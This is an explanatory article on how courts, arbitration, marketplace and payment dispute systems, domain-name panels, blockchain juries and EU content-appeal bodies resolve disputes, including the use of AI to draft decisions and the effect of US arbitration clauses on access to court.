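# Automated Dispute Resolution and the Courts

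## Courts, arbitration and the ways a dispute leaves court

Automated dispute resolution is the use of software to settle or decide disputes between people or companies. The software may only carry documents and messages between the sides, or it may weigh the evidence and write the decision. Public courts use some of this software, and private businesses run much of the rest. For example, online marketplaces use it to rule on refunds, and some arbitration services use AI to draft rulings. A court could have heard many of the disputes these businesses handle. Lawyers call any body that decides a dispute, public or private, a forum.

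### What a civil court supplies

A civil court hears disputes over matters such as debts, contracts, property and injuries, rather than crimes. The claimant (called the plaintiff in American usage) files a claim against the defendant, and a judge decides it. The decision binds both of them, even if the defendant did not want to take part. The judge normally gives reasons in public, and a higher court can correct mistakes on appeal. If the loser will not pay, the state can enforce the decision by taking money from a bank account or seizing goods. Some published rulings also become precedents, which guide or bind later decisions.

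Precedent is one reason a court case can matter to people who have no part in it. The UK Supreme Court made this argument in 2017, when the trade union UNISON challenged the fees that the government had introduced in employment tribunals, the specialist courts for workplace claims. Government papers had treated tribunals as a service of value only to their users and to people who earn their living there. *Unison in the Supreme Court* (Public Law for Everyone, 2017) reproduces the passages in which the judges disagreed. They cited Donoghue v Stevenson, the 1932 case that established that manufacturers must take care for the safety of consumers. To call that ruling worthless to everyone but Mrs Donoghue, the lawyers and the judges, they wrote, "would be absurd". They added that employers have reason to respect employment rights as long as workers could bring a claim, even if few do.

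Few county court claims in England and Wales reach trial. People and companies filed 571,250 claims between April and June 2026, the most in any quarter since 2009, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). In the same quarter, the Law Gazette (2026) reported, defendants contested 82,000 claims and 12,000 went to trial. (A claim filed in one quarter may reach trial in another, so these are not all the same cases.) Of the 368,000 judgments, 94% were default judgments, which a court typically enters when the defendant doesn't respond and which don't involve a judge weighing both sides' evidence. So for a small debt, the realistic comparison for a private forum is often a default judgment rather than a reasoned ruling after a trial.

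### Negotiation, mediation, arbitration and online dispute resolution

In a negotiation the two sides talk, and nothing binds either of them until they agree. Mediation adds a neutral person who helps them reach a settlement but cannot impose one. Arbitration is closer to a court case. It is a private procedure that rests on the parties' agreement and ends in an award, the arbitrator's final decision, which the courts will normally enforce. An arbitration clause is a contract term that sends future disputes to arbitration instead of court.

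The winner of an arbitration can ask a court to confirm the award, which turns it into an enforceable judgment. The loser can ask a court to annul the award (vacatur in US law, setting aside in other systems), but only on limited grounds. Arbitration is usually private, and there is usually no appeal to a higher body that would decide the case afresh.

Online dispute resolution means settling or deciding a dispute through software and remote communication, with or without AI. The term describes how the parties and the forum interact, so it can apply to a negotiation, mediation, arbitration or court case.

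Two legal texts give arbitration much of its force. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a written arbitration clause in a contract involving commerce is "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable" except on grounds that would undo any contract or under a chapter that Congress added in 2022, according to the United States Code's *Validity, irrevocability, and enforcement of agreements to arbitrate* (2023). Other sections of the *Federal Arbitration Act* let a court pause a lawsuit that belongs in arbitration, order an unwilling party to arbitrate, and confirm the award. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, requires courts in member states to give effect to agreements to arbitrate, as LegaCarta's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* explains, and to enforce awards made abroad unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. *Contracting States*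 lists 172 parties to the treaty, though Article I of the *Convention done at New York June 10, 1958* (1958) allows each state to limit its obligations to disputes that its own law treats as commercial.

### Jurisdiction and legitimacy

Jurisdiction is the authority to decide a given dispute. A court gets it from a constitution or a statute, and an arbitrator gets it from the parties' agreement and the law that backs that agreement. Legitimacy is separate and has two senses. A forum is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to decide, which is a moral and political judgment about its procedure and the source of its power. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if the people affected accept it, which surveys can measure. A forum can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, buyers may be happy with a refund system that gives sellers no hearing, and residents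 may distrust a local court even though it is fair.

People who work in arbitration disagree about what gives a decision-maker the right to decide when AI is involved. In a debate in the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Are AI-Assisted Awards Enforceable Under the New York Convention?* (2026), Federico Ast, founder of the dispute resolution platform Kleros, argued that an award's legitimacy comes from the parties' consent and the integrity of the procedure. On that view, the decision-maker need not be human. Sophie Nappert, an independent arbitrator, replied that human beings want thoughtful rather than mechanical rule, and saw a valid argument that an award contains a human element that AI might enhance but not replace.

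Ast runs a business that would gain from the first view, though he added the condition that the consent must be genuine and not manufactured. Two companies with lawyers can meet that condition easily enough, but it is much less clear that a shopper meets it by ticking a box under terms that few people read.

### Three routes out of court

Sometimes a platform decides the dispute and moves the money. For example, a buyer tells an online marketplace that a parcel never came, and the marketplace checks the tracking record and refunds the buyer out of the seller's balance. Neither party goes to court, and the platform doesn't need a court to enforce the result because it already controls the payment. The loser may still be free to sue afterwards, but would already have lost the money.

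Other disputes leave court because a contract requires arbitration. Typically a company writes an arbitration clause into its standard terms, and the customer or employee accepts it along with the other terms. The company may appear before the same forum many times, which makes it a repeat player, while each customer will probably appear once.

In the remaining route, the one arbitration's defenders tend to have in mind, both sides choose a private forum, usually because they are businesses from different countries and neither wants to litigate in the other's courts. The Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre received 388 arbitrations in 2025 worth about $16.2 billion, an average of roughly $42 million each, according to the International Bar Association's *Arbitration revamped*. Singapore's centre took on 886 new matters, 89% of them international.

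Even here, how much say each side has varies from contract to contract. Huawei Sun, a lawyer in Beijing, told the International Bar Association that Chinese companies used to accept whatever clause the other side proposed because they "didn't know the significance of the arbitration clause". This route differs from a clause in standard terms in how much say each side has.

### Three degrees of automation

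How much of the decision AI makes is separate from how the dispute reached the decision-maker. In its most limited role, AI assists by searching documents, summarising evidence or translating, and a person decides.

In other systems AI drafts the decision, and a human reviewer checks, changes or approves it. In AI-led arbitration, for example, AI analyses the case and drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. According to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator was the first AI-assisted system from a major arbitration institution.

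Finally, AI may decide a dispute alone. In arbitration, this produces a fully automated award, which no human arbitrator has reviewed or signed. A platform that issues refunds by algorithm has automated its decisions to the same degree, although its refunds are not arbitral awards.

Drafting is hard to separate from deciding because an arbitrator's signature does not show how much thought went into the decision. Ast argued that an arbitrator who signs an AI draft without independently evaluating the case has not given the parties what they bargained for, much as if an intern had written it. Pietro Ortolani, a professor of digital conflict resolution who took part in the same debate, compared the AI to a tribunal secretary, who assists the arbitrators. National authorities already differ on how much of the work a secretary may do.

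### Why disputes move

A claimant has to decide whether a forum is worth using at all. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *V* the value of the claim, and *C* the cost of using the forum, counting fees, any lawyer and the claimant's own time. Someone who cares only about the money will bring the claim when

*p* × *V* > *C*.

Take a £400 claim over a faulty washing machine. Every figure in this example is illustrative.

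| | Court | Online forum |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the claim (*V*) | £400 | £400 |
| Chance of winning (*p*) | 60% | 50% |
| Expected return (*p* × *V*) | £240 | £200 |
| Fee | £50 | £10 |
| Time, at £12 an hour | £180 (15 hours) | £24 (2 hours) |
| Travel | £30 | none |
| Total cost (*C*) | £260 | £34 |
| Expected gain or loss | −£20 | +£166 |

The claimant stays out of court and goes online, even though the online forum offers a worse chance of winning.

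If the chances and costs stay fixed, court becomes worth using for claims above about £433 (£260 divided by 0.6), and the online forum for claims above £68 (£34 divided by 0.5). Claims between those amounts get a hearing only if the online forum exists. Between £433 and £2,260, the forum takes claims that would otherwise go to court, because it leaves the claimant better off. Above £2,260, the court's better odds outweigh its higher cost.

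The example leaves out that a successful claimant often gets the court fee back, which favours court. It also assumes that every successful claimant gets paid. If losing defendants pay only two out of three court judgments, while the online forum holds the money and always pays out, the effective chance in court drops from 60% to 40%, and the online forum is then better for the claimant at every size of claim. A cheap forum lets in weak claims as well as good small ones. With £400 at stake, a claimant needs a 65% chance of winning to break even in court, but only 8.5% online.

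The UK Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way in the UNISON case. It held that even an affordable fee can block access to justice if it makes a claim "futile or irrational", as when no sensible person would sue for a modest sum without being nearly certain of winning, recovering the fee and collecting the whole award. The fees for taking a case to a hearing ranged from £390 to £1,200, according to Counsel's *The many not the few*. A worker claiming £500 and facing a £390 fee would need a 78% chance of winning to break even on average, or 44% if winning also meant recovering the fee.

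After the fees came in, claims fell by around 70%. In his judgment, Lord Reed called the fall "so sharp, so substantial, and so sustained" that many people must have found the fees unaffordable, as Pinsent Masons reported. He also accepted that deterring frivolous cases can improve access to justice overall. The size of the drop shows how strongly cost affects filing, but not how many of the claims that were never filed had merit.

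### Cost, delay and unmet need

Parties also have to wait, and recent figures on delay are mixed. In England and Wales, the median small claim that reached trial in April to June 2026 had taken 41 weeks, slightly longer than a year earlier, while larger claims took 55.9 weeks, about six weeks less, according to Legal Futures. For 2025 as a whole, the medians were 39.3 and 60.7 weeks, both shorter than in 2024, according to Legal Futures' *“We’re making progress” says minister as county court delays fall* (2026). A shift towards simpler money claims, which the Law Gazette (2026) noted in the figures for late 2025, may explain part of that improvement.

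Other queues are longer or growing. Civil cases in Auckland were waiting close to 700 days, according to NBR's *Civil litigation wait times approach 700 days in Auckland* (2026). Claimants in the UK's employment tribunals no longer pay the fees that UNISON challenged. *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026) reports that these tribunals had a record 70,000 single claims outstanding, with new claims up 28% and completed ones down 6%.

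Court statistics don't count people who never file. The Legal Services Corporation (2022), which funds civil legal aid in the United States, uses the term "justice gap" for the difference between the civil legal help that low-income Americans need and the help available. In its latest survey, low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. The organisations it funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them. Both figures appear in the Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026), a funding request, so it had a reason to stress the shortfall. It is not in doubt, however, that the US Constitution guarantees a lawyer to people accused of crimes but not to parties in civil cases.

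The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, surveyed 17,688 people in 2023. Of those with a legal need, 32% had one that went unmet, mainly because they did not manage to get professional help. The survey covered the general population, so its 32% is not comparable with the American 92%.

An unmet legal need also doesn't always mean that someone would otherwise have sued. An older study for the same Board found that courts, tribunals and similar procedures resolved only about one in 20 disputes, according to Legal Futures' *Fewer than one in ten people with legal problems see a lawyer*. The study did not find a broad crisis of access to justice, and it described doing nothing as sometimes "entirely rational". The cost calculation predicts that choice when a claim is small and the forum is expensive. How reassuring this is depends on whether the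 forum has to be so expensive.

### New claims or diverted ones

If bringing a claim becomes cheaper, courts may lose cases, or people may bring claims that they would otherwise have dropped. US federal courts offer some evidence, because chatbots have recently made it much cheaper to draft a legal complaint. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million civil filings from 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% after it.

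The raw counts are more informative than the share. Filings by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, an increase of 2,271, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by 1,017. Even if that entire drop came from people who replaced a lawyer with a chatbot, it would account for less than half of the increase. The data behind *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) show a similar pattern. In the 89 main federal districts, the share of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% every year from 2005 to 2022. By 2025, the number of such cases was 62% above its 2019 level, while the number of cases with lawyers on both sides was 3% lower.

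The rise looks more like new claims than diverted ones, though the timing alone cannot prove that AI caused it. Cohen-Sasson could not observe who had used a chatbot and inferred it from the style of the complaints. Those that looked AI-written came disproportionately from first-time filers, which fits the idea that easier drafting brings in new people. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-written, against 53.6% of comparable complaints without signs of AI, and their win rate was no higher.

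All of these claims were filed in public courts, so they are evidence of what happens when filing gets cheaper, not of how many cases a private forum draws away from the courts. Even a large caseload at the private forum would not establish that number. A researcher would need to compare court filings for the same kind of dispute before and after the forum opened.

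## Platforms that decide disputes and carry out the result

A marketplace can carry out its own decisions because it holds the seller's money. Other private forums have similar control over a user's account or an internet address.

Normally, a buyer whose parcel never came would have to sue the seller to get the money back. If a marketplace has already refunded the buyer, the seller would have to sue instead, and few sellers will do that over a $100 sale.

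### A marketplace dispute from complaint to refund

Suppose a buyer on eBay pays for a new phone and receives a used one. The process that follows goes back to 2003, when eBay hired Colin Rule as its first full-time employee for dispute resolution. In *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, Rule (2017) compares the process to a staircase, in which the buyer first identifies the problem, the two sides then negotiate, and eBay decides whatever they couldn't settle.

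The buyer starts with a form that lists possible problems. In Rule's design, the form had no free-text box, because eBay's data had shown that the first message set the tone for the rest of the conversation, and the buyer was usually the angry one. Software turned the buyer's choices into a neutral opening message. The seller, who already had the money and wanted to avoid a bad rating, then got the first chance to write in their own words. Rule's team also renamed "fraud alerts" as "Item Not Received" disputes, since the parcel might only be late.

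The seller then has three business days to resolve the problem, according to eBay's *Manage returns, missing items and refunds for sellers*, a guide on its Australian site. In the meantime, eBay may hold the disputed $100. If the buyer and seller can't agree, either can ask eBay to decide. If eBay finds that the phone doesn't match the listing, the buyer returns it at the seller's expense and gets a refund. A seller who disagrees has 30 days to appeal with new evidence, such as photographs, and eBay usually gives its final answer within 48 hours.

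PayPal runs a similar process for payments on many other sites. Under its terms as updated in January 2026, a buyer must open a dispute within 180 days of payment or, if the item is not as described, within 30 days of delivery if that is sooner. PayPal freezes the money in the seller's account. The buyer then has 20 days to turn the dispute into a formal claim, or PayPal closes it. PayPal decides "in its sole discretion", though the buyer can appeal by offering new information or pointing to an error.

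These systems can resolve small disputes for free and prevent others from arising, which courts find hard to do. Rule points out that few people would pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute, so eBay charged no fee and treated the cost as an investment in keeping its customers. When many buyers and sellers were arguing over who should pay for return postage, eBay made sellers' return terms more detailed and easier to see in the listing. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the next quarter.

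But a cheap process covers only a narrow claim. In *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process*, Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel (2014) imagine a phone whose defective battery starts a fire that burns the buyer's family. eBay would refund the price of the phone, but the buyer would have to sue to recover any other losses.

A seller who loses a dispute may have no outside body except a court to review the decision. In 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints about financial firms in the UK, decided a case in which eBay had refunded a buyer who also kept the item. The seller, Miss C, said eBay had first told her she could appeal and then that she couldn't. The ombudsman accepted that she had lost both her goods and her money. But he could not review the refund decision, because eBay's unregulated marketplace company had made it and he only had power over eBay's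 regulated payments company. Miss C could still sue at her own expense.

A marketplace may also not be neutral. In the conference slides *Online Dispute Resolution and the UDRP*, Rule (2009) called eBay a "third party convenor" that buys and sells nothing. By 2017 Rule was writing that users rarely saw the company as impartial, because it also sets fees, ranks listings and suspends accounts. eBay writes the rules it applies, too. In May 2026 it cut the time for some complaints about coins and bullion to three days, according to *eBay Shortens Money Back Guarantee For Coins & Bullion To 3 Days* (Morton, 2026).

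### Where the figure of 60 million comes from

Writers on online dispute resolution often repeat that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year. Rule cites a February 2015 BBC News story about online courts for this number, but Del Duca and colleagues had already used it in 2014, without a source, next to company statistics from the end of 2010. The number is therefore at least twelve years old. Rule, a former eBay employee, also contributed to the 2014 article.

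The figure of 60 million disputes a year is also hard to reconcile with others in Rule's article, which puts eBay's sales at more than $80 billion a year and the share of purchases that go wrong at about 1%. If 60 million disputes are 1% of purchases, eBay had 6 billion purchases a year at an average of around $13, but the average dispute was over $100. Expensive items may well cause more disputes, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that one of the numbers is wrong or that they come from different years.

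Tens of millions of eBay's disputes were "unpaid item" cases, in which the winner of an auction never paid. The seller normally still had the item and had lost only eBay's fee, which Del Duca and colleagues put at no more than 1–2% of the price. On a $100 sale that is $2 at most, and nobody would sue for it. Rule's comparison of eBay's caseload with that of the courts is therefore a poor measure of how many cases eBay has taken from the courts.

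Software handled eBay's unpaid-item cases without staff. The buyer could pay, show proof of payment or decline to pay. If the seller wasn't satisfied, the buyer got a strike, and eBay suspended buyers who got too many strikes in a short time. Buyers could appeal, but eBay didn't tell them that the software automatically granted every first appeal. Because 98% of appeals were first appeals, employees had to read very few.

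Visa processed 106 million card payment disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026). A forecast in PayPal's *The evolution of dispute management* (2025) put the total number of card payment disputes at 261 million in 2025, rising to 324 million by 2028.

### Card chargebacks

In a chargeback, the buyer complains to the bank that issued the card, and the bank can reverse the payment. The seller can respond with evidence. The bank is not a party to the sale, although the buyer is its customer.

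US law has regulated how credit card companies handle disputed charges for half a century. Van Loo (2020) reports in *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* that through the 1960s, card companies often ignored customers who complained about a wrong charge. The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 gave credit card users the right to challenge a charge for goods that never arrived or did not match what they had ordered. Before ruling against the customer, the card issuer must conduct a reasonable investigation and explain its reasons, within 90 days at most. If the customer asks, it must also supply the documents behind its decision.

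Van Loo compares this with what happened to Elah Feder, who tried to send her new landlord, Steven, a $1,500 deposit through the payment app Venmo. She typed "Stephen" and paid a stranger. The stranger admitted in writing that the payment was a mistake but refused to return the money unless Venmo told him to, and Venmo would not step in. Feder's remaining option was to sue.

A chargeback can bypass the marketplace's own process. In another complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a buyer disputed the payment for a television, and the seller sent eBay a photograph of the set switched on. eBay replied that the decision was up to the buyer's financial institution. When the institution sided with the buyer, eBay took the refund from the seller's account. Buyers can't use both routes at once. They may still go to the card issuer after losing at PayPal, but they can't go to the card issuer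 first and then to PayPal.

Either side can still sue after a chargeback. To recover the money, the seller has to sue if the bank reversed the payment, and the buyer has to sue if it didn't.

Visa's new AI tools help review documents and support decisions, and one drafts merchants' responses, according to FStech's *Visa rolls out suite of AI-powered dispute resolution tools*. AI may therefore help write the merchant's case and also help the bank assess it.

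### The corporation as courthouse

In *The Corporation as Courthouse* (2016), law professor Rory Van Loo argues that scholars who worry about consumers losing access to court focus too much on arbitration. He points out that few consumer disputes reach arbitration, whereas institutions such as Apple's customer service department handle hundreds of millions a year. Some companies handle only complaints about themselves, while others decide disputes between two outsiders. Van Loo's example of the second kind is American Express ruling on a sale between a shopper and the retailer Home Depot.

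Van Loo sees advantages in companies handling disputes. They can compensate people on a scale that courts can't, and they have a reason to keep the customer. But they guard their methods as trade secrets, and some have considered a customer's social network when deciding how to handle a complaint. Van Loo would prefer that government agencies supervise these processes, with courts playing at best a limited part.

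The later article uses Amazon to show how much can be at stake. If a buyer claims a refund, the seller has three days to respond, and Amazon deducts the money from the seller's account if it sides with the buyer. The claim also counts towards the seller's rate of defective orders. Amazon deactivates accounts with a rate above 1%, and for a business that sells mainly through Amazon, deactivation can lead to layoffs or bankruptcy. The seller can appeal, but has to submit a plan for putting things right, and some sellers admit to things they didn't do because that works better.

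Competitors can also exploit the system. In one case a rival accused a small seller of infringing its patents, and Amazon removed the seller's best-selling product, a sleep aid for puppies. The seller had to sue in federal court while it was losing sales. It alleged that one patent dated from 1895 and another covered an unrelated Japanese combustion device.

Van Loo says Amazon handles hundreds of millions of disputes a year, more than all US courts combined, and cites a 2017 book that Rule co-wrote. This figure calls for the same caution as eBay's, since many of these disputes would never have reached a court.

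Van Loo wants large platforms to meet legal minimums like those for card issuers, and suggests options such as an independent appeals board and class actions by users. The evidence for unfairness is mostly individual stories, and Van Loo grants that it is hard to know how typical they are. There is also no agreed way to tell whether extra procedure is worth its cost. Still, card issuers decide huge numbers of disputes under a law that requires them to investigate and give reasons, so at least those two duties seem affordable on a large scale.

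### Domain names

The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) applies when someone registers another party's trademark as an internet address, often to sell the address to the trademark's owner or to deceive customers. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain-name system, adopted the policy in 1999. Anyone who registers a .com address accepts the policy in the contract with the registrar, the company that sells the address.

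The trademark owner files a complaint with one of several providers that ICANN has approved. The registrar then locks the address, so that its holder can't transfer it while the case is open. The holder has 20 days to respond, and a panel of one or three people normally decides from the documents alone. The trademark owner has to prove three things:

- The address is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark.
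- The holder has no right to the address or legitimate interest in it.
- The holder registered it and is using it in bad faith.

The panel can order the registrar to cancel the address or transfer it to the trademark owner, but it can't award damages. The registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the decision. To block it, the holder must show within that time that they have sued the trademark owner in a court that the owner accepted when filing the complaint. The registrar then leaves the address as it is until the lawsuit ends. A trademark owner who loses before the panel can still bring an ordinary trademark claim in court.

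A court doesn't have to agree with the panel. For example, a panel ordered the company that held barcelona.com to hand it to the city council, but in 2003 a US appeals court ruled for the company and gave no weight to the panel's decision.

The UDRP also served as a model for eBay. In 2005, car sellers complained that buyers were demanding extras and threatening bad ratings if they didn't get them. Rule and colleagues set up a procedure in which outside reviewers decided whether a rating was fair. They changed two features of the UDRP. Complainants under the UDRP could choose the provider they thought most favourable, so eBay assigned cases to three providers in rotation. Reviewers also followed four written criteria instead of earlier decisions. Filing cost $130. If the seller won, the rating no longer counted towards the seller's score, but the comment stayed up with a note that a reviewer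 had found it unwarranted.

### Juries of users

Some platforms let other users decide disputes, rather than a bank or the platform's own staff. Taobao, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, began using volunteer juries in 2012. Buyers and sellers with a good record on the site look at both sides' evidence online and vote, and Taobao carries out the majority's decision. The jurors know how trade on the site works, and they don't lose money if they vote with the minority.

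Jurors decide disputes on Kleros, a platform that Federico Ast founded. Kleros runs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party controls. Jurors stake cryptocurrency, and an algorithm selects some of them for each case. Lehmann explains in *The New York Convention's Borderline* that they receive the evidence electronically and vote without meeting or knowing each other. Jurors who vote with the majority get a fee and a share of the money that the minority loses. Those in the minority get no fee and lose some or all of their stake.

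Suppose a web designer and a client disagree about whether a website is finished. Three jurors each stake $20, and those in the majority each get a $10 fee (the amounts are illustrative). If two vote for the designer and one for the client, the juror in the minority loses $20. The other two split that money and collect their fees, so each gains $20. If all three agree, each gains $10.

Suppose a juror has read the evidence and thinks the client is right, but believes each of the other jurors has a 70% chance of voting for the designer.

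| How the other two vote | Chance | Juror votes for the designer | Juror votes for the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both for the designer | 49% | +$10 | −$20 |
| One for each side | 42% | +$20 | +$20 |
| Both for the client | 9% | −$20 | +$10 |
| **Average result** | | **+$11.50** | **−$0.50** |

The juror does $12 better on average by voting for the side they think is wrong. The calculation depends only on how the other jurors are likely to vote, not on the juror's own opinion of the case.

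The system's defenders expect this to produce good decisions anyway. They rely on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. In the same way, jurors who can't talk to each other may all vote for the true answer because they expect everyone else to find it. If the juror in the example thought the others had a 70% chance of voting for the client, an honest vote would be the profitable one.

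Lehmann objects that this method fails when the right answer is hard to see. Two perceptive jurors may both realise that a defendant is innocent while a third doesn't. If each of the two assumes that the others are ordinary jurors who will vote guilty, both will vote guilty too, and the defendant loses although most of the jury believed the defendant was innocent. If the jurors could talk to each other, they would discover that they agreed. Some systems allow appeals to a jury twice as large, at a higher fee, but its members face the same incentive. The method therefore seems better suited to simple questions, such as whether a parcel arrived, than to cases where careful reading changes the answer. Lehmann accepts that it could be a cheap way to resolve small disputes.

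If the disputed money is already in escrow on the blockchain, a program pays the winner automatically, and the loser would have to sue to get it back. If some or all of the money isn't in escrow, the winner needs a court to collect it. Lehmann doubts that courts would have to enforce the result as an arbitral award.

### Removed posts and closed accounts

Social media companies decide disputes about speech, such as whether to restore a user's post or account, or remove someone else's post. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users appeal these decisions internally. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions this way in the Act's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them.

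Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created and funded the Oversight Board, an outside body that can overrule its decisions about content. Van Loo notes that the Board publishes its reasons and gives weight to its earlier decisions. Meta has committed to following the Board's ruling on the post in question unless that would break the law. The Board can also influence Meta's rules, but Meta can reject its wider policy recommendations. The Board picks its own cases and decides a few dozen a year out of hundreds of thousands of appeals. Users whose cases it doesn't take can accept Meta's decision or sue.

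Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users bring a dispute with a platform to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, and the platform has to engage with that body in good faith. The decision binds neither side, and both can go to court.

One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, which began with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board. It charges platforms a fee for each case and is free for users (RTÉ, 2025). In roughly its first ten months, it received about 3,300 disputes that it had the power to decide (Appeals Centre Europe, 2025). Between April 2025 and March 2026, it received 12,400 (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026). The increase came partly from accepting disputes about Instagram and account suspensions.

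In those twelve months the Centre made about 10,300 decisions, each taking 65 days on average. But it reviewed the disputed content in only about 2,900 of them. In the other 72%, the platform didn't send the content, and the Centre decided for the user by default. When it reviewed the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

| Type of dispute | Decisions after reviewing the content | Decided against the platform |
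|---|---|---|
| Platform left up a post that someone had reported | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed the user's post | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended the user's account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Including defaults would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, but a default doesn't show whether the platform was right. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* gives an earlier figure that combines defaults with other decisions, reporting that the Centre had overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on.

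Even the 59% doesn't measure how often platforms decide wrongly, because people choose which decisions to challenge, and about half of the reviewed cases concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up, much of it reported by campaigning organisations. In the other reviewed cases, the Centre ruled against the platform about 48% of the time.

Users with suspended accounts fare worst. They brought more than 5,000 disputes within the Centre's scope, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. In some cases the platforms said they couldn't find it. Most of the other users won by default, but a default decision doesn't reopen an account unless the platform chooses to act on it.

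Platforms don't consistently report whether they follow the Centre's decisions. Meta restored an artistic nude by a Czech photographer after the Centre found that it complied with the rules. In hate speech cases, the Centre issued more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three organisations had reported. About two-thirds went against the platforms, but the Centre knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In the rest, the platforms rejected the decision or didn't reply.

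A platform that disagrees with the Centre doesn't need to sue, because it can leave things as they are. A user who wins but doesn't get the account back has to take the platform to court.

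## How arbitration clauses move claims out of court

In the United States, a customer or worker who wants to sue a company may find that they gave up that option when they opened an account or took the job, because the standard terms contained an arbitration clause.

*Forced Arbitration in the Fortune 500* (Horton 2025) describes the case of Sheri Shelton, who delivered orders for Walmart through its Spark platform. She sued in a California court, arguing that Walmart had wrongly treated her and 14,506 other drivers as independent contractors and so had denied them overtime and breaks. She claimed about $17.8 million for the group, or roughly $1,200 each.

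Walmart replied that Shelton had accepted an agreement on the platform before she started work. In it, she had promised to arbitrate any dispute, to bring claims only for herself and not for a group, and to let the arbitrator decide whether her claim belonged in arbitration. The court enforced the agreement and sent the case to private arbitration six months after Shelton filed it.

Lawyers call Walmart's request a motion to compel arbitration. The judge considers whether the two sides agreed to arbitrate and whether their agreement covers the dispute, but not who is right about the overtime. If there is an agreement and it covers the dispute, the judge pauses the lawsuit.

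### When a click counts as agreement

The company has to show that the person agreed to the clause, but not that they read it. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable user would have noticed the terms and understood that clicking meant accepting them. In a 2026 case against the website operator Zeus Networks, the link to the terms was in small, dim grey type below the main buttons, and the page didn't mention arbitration. An appeals court held that the subscriber hadn't agreed, according to the College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Feliu Case Summaries* (2026). Companies can also fail to show agreement when they add a clause later. Gonzalez, Rosenthal and Zavala (2026), in *2026 Int'l Arbitration Trends*, describe a ruling that people who joined the cryptocurrency exchange Binance under its 2017 terms had no notice of a clause it added in 2019.

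After an Amtrak train crash in Missouri, whether an injured passenger could go to court depended partly on how someone had booked the seat. Some passengers had tickets bought by friends or colleagues, who had ticked a box to accept arbitration. A federal judge ruled in 2026 that these passengers had accepted the clause by boarding the train. But the clause didn't bind a passenger with a ticket bought by phone, because there was no evidence of sufficient notice.

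### The class-action waiver

In a class action, one lawsuit covers many people with the same complaint. A class-action waiver is a promise not to take part in one.

The US Supreme Court made class-action waivers much easier to enforce in AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011). Vincent and Liza Concepcion complained that AT&T had advertised a free phone and then charged them about $30 in sales tax. Under California law, a company generally couldn't use its standard terms to block class actions over small sums. The Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode this rule, because group proceedings would make arbitration slower and more formal. In Epic Systems v. Lewis (2018), it extended the result to workers. Federal labour law protects employees who act together, but the Court held that this doesn't entitle them to bring group claims if they have agreed to arbitrate individually.

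The class-action waiver matters most when each person has lost very little. In April 2026, a jury found that the concert company Live Nation had overcharged fans by an average of $1.72 a ticket, in a case brought by a group of states. The law triples that to $5.16, according to Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*. Few fans would spend an evening filling in forms for $5.16, even if they were certain to win. A class action can still be worthwhile, because one set of lawyers proves the same facts for everyone.

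Many companies responded to Concepcion by adding arbitration clauses. Horton cites a study of 100 large consumer businesses in which the number with arbitration clauses rose from 21 in about 2008 to 66 in about 2018. Almost all the clauses barred class actions. The share of franchise agreements with a clause rose much less, from 40% to 45% in one sample, perhaps because franchisees rarely have thousands of identical small claims.

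### Who decides whether the clause is valid

When a worker argues that the arbitration agreement is itself unfair and therefore void, a judge would normally decide the question. But many agreements contain a delegation clause, which lets arbitrators rule on their own jurisdiction.

The Supreme Court upheld a delegation clause in Rent-A-Center v. Jackson (2010). Antonio Jackson had sued his employer for race discrimination and argued that the whole arbitration agreement was unfair. The Court held that because he had not challenged the delegation clause specifically, the arbitrator would decide whether the agreement was valid.

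Letting the arbitrator decide whether an arbitration agreement is fair spares the parties a court fight over where their dispute will be heard. The drawback is that the arbitrator's job depends on that same agreement. In the Amtrak case, passengers argued that the clause violated their constitutional right of access to the courts, and the judge sent even that question to the arbitrator.

Some workers can avoid arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act exempts transport workers, and in 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the exemption can cover drivers who deliver goods from another state without crossing a state line themselves. Since 2022, people who allege sexual harassment or assault have also been able to choose court despite an earlier arbitration clause. One appeals court has ruled that they can bring the rest of their case in court too.

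### The European rule for consumers

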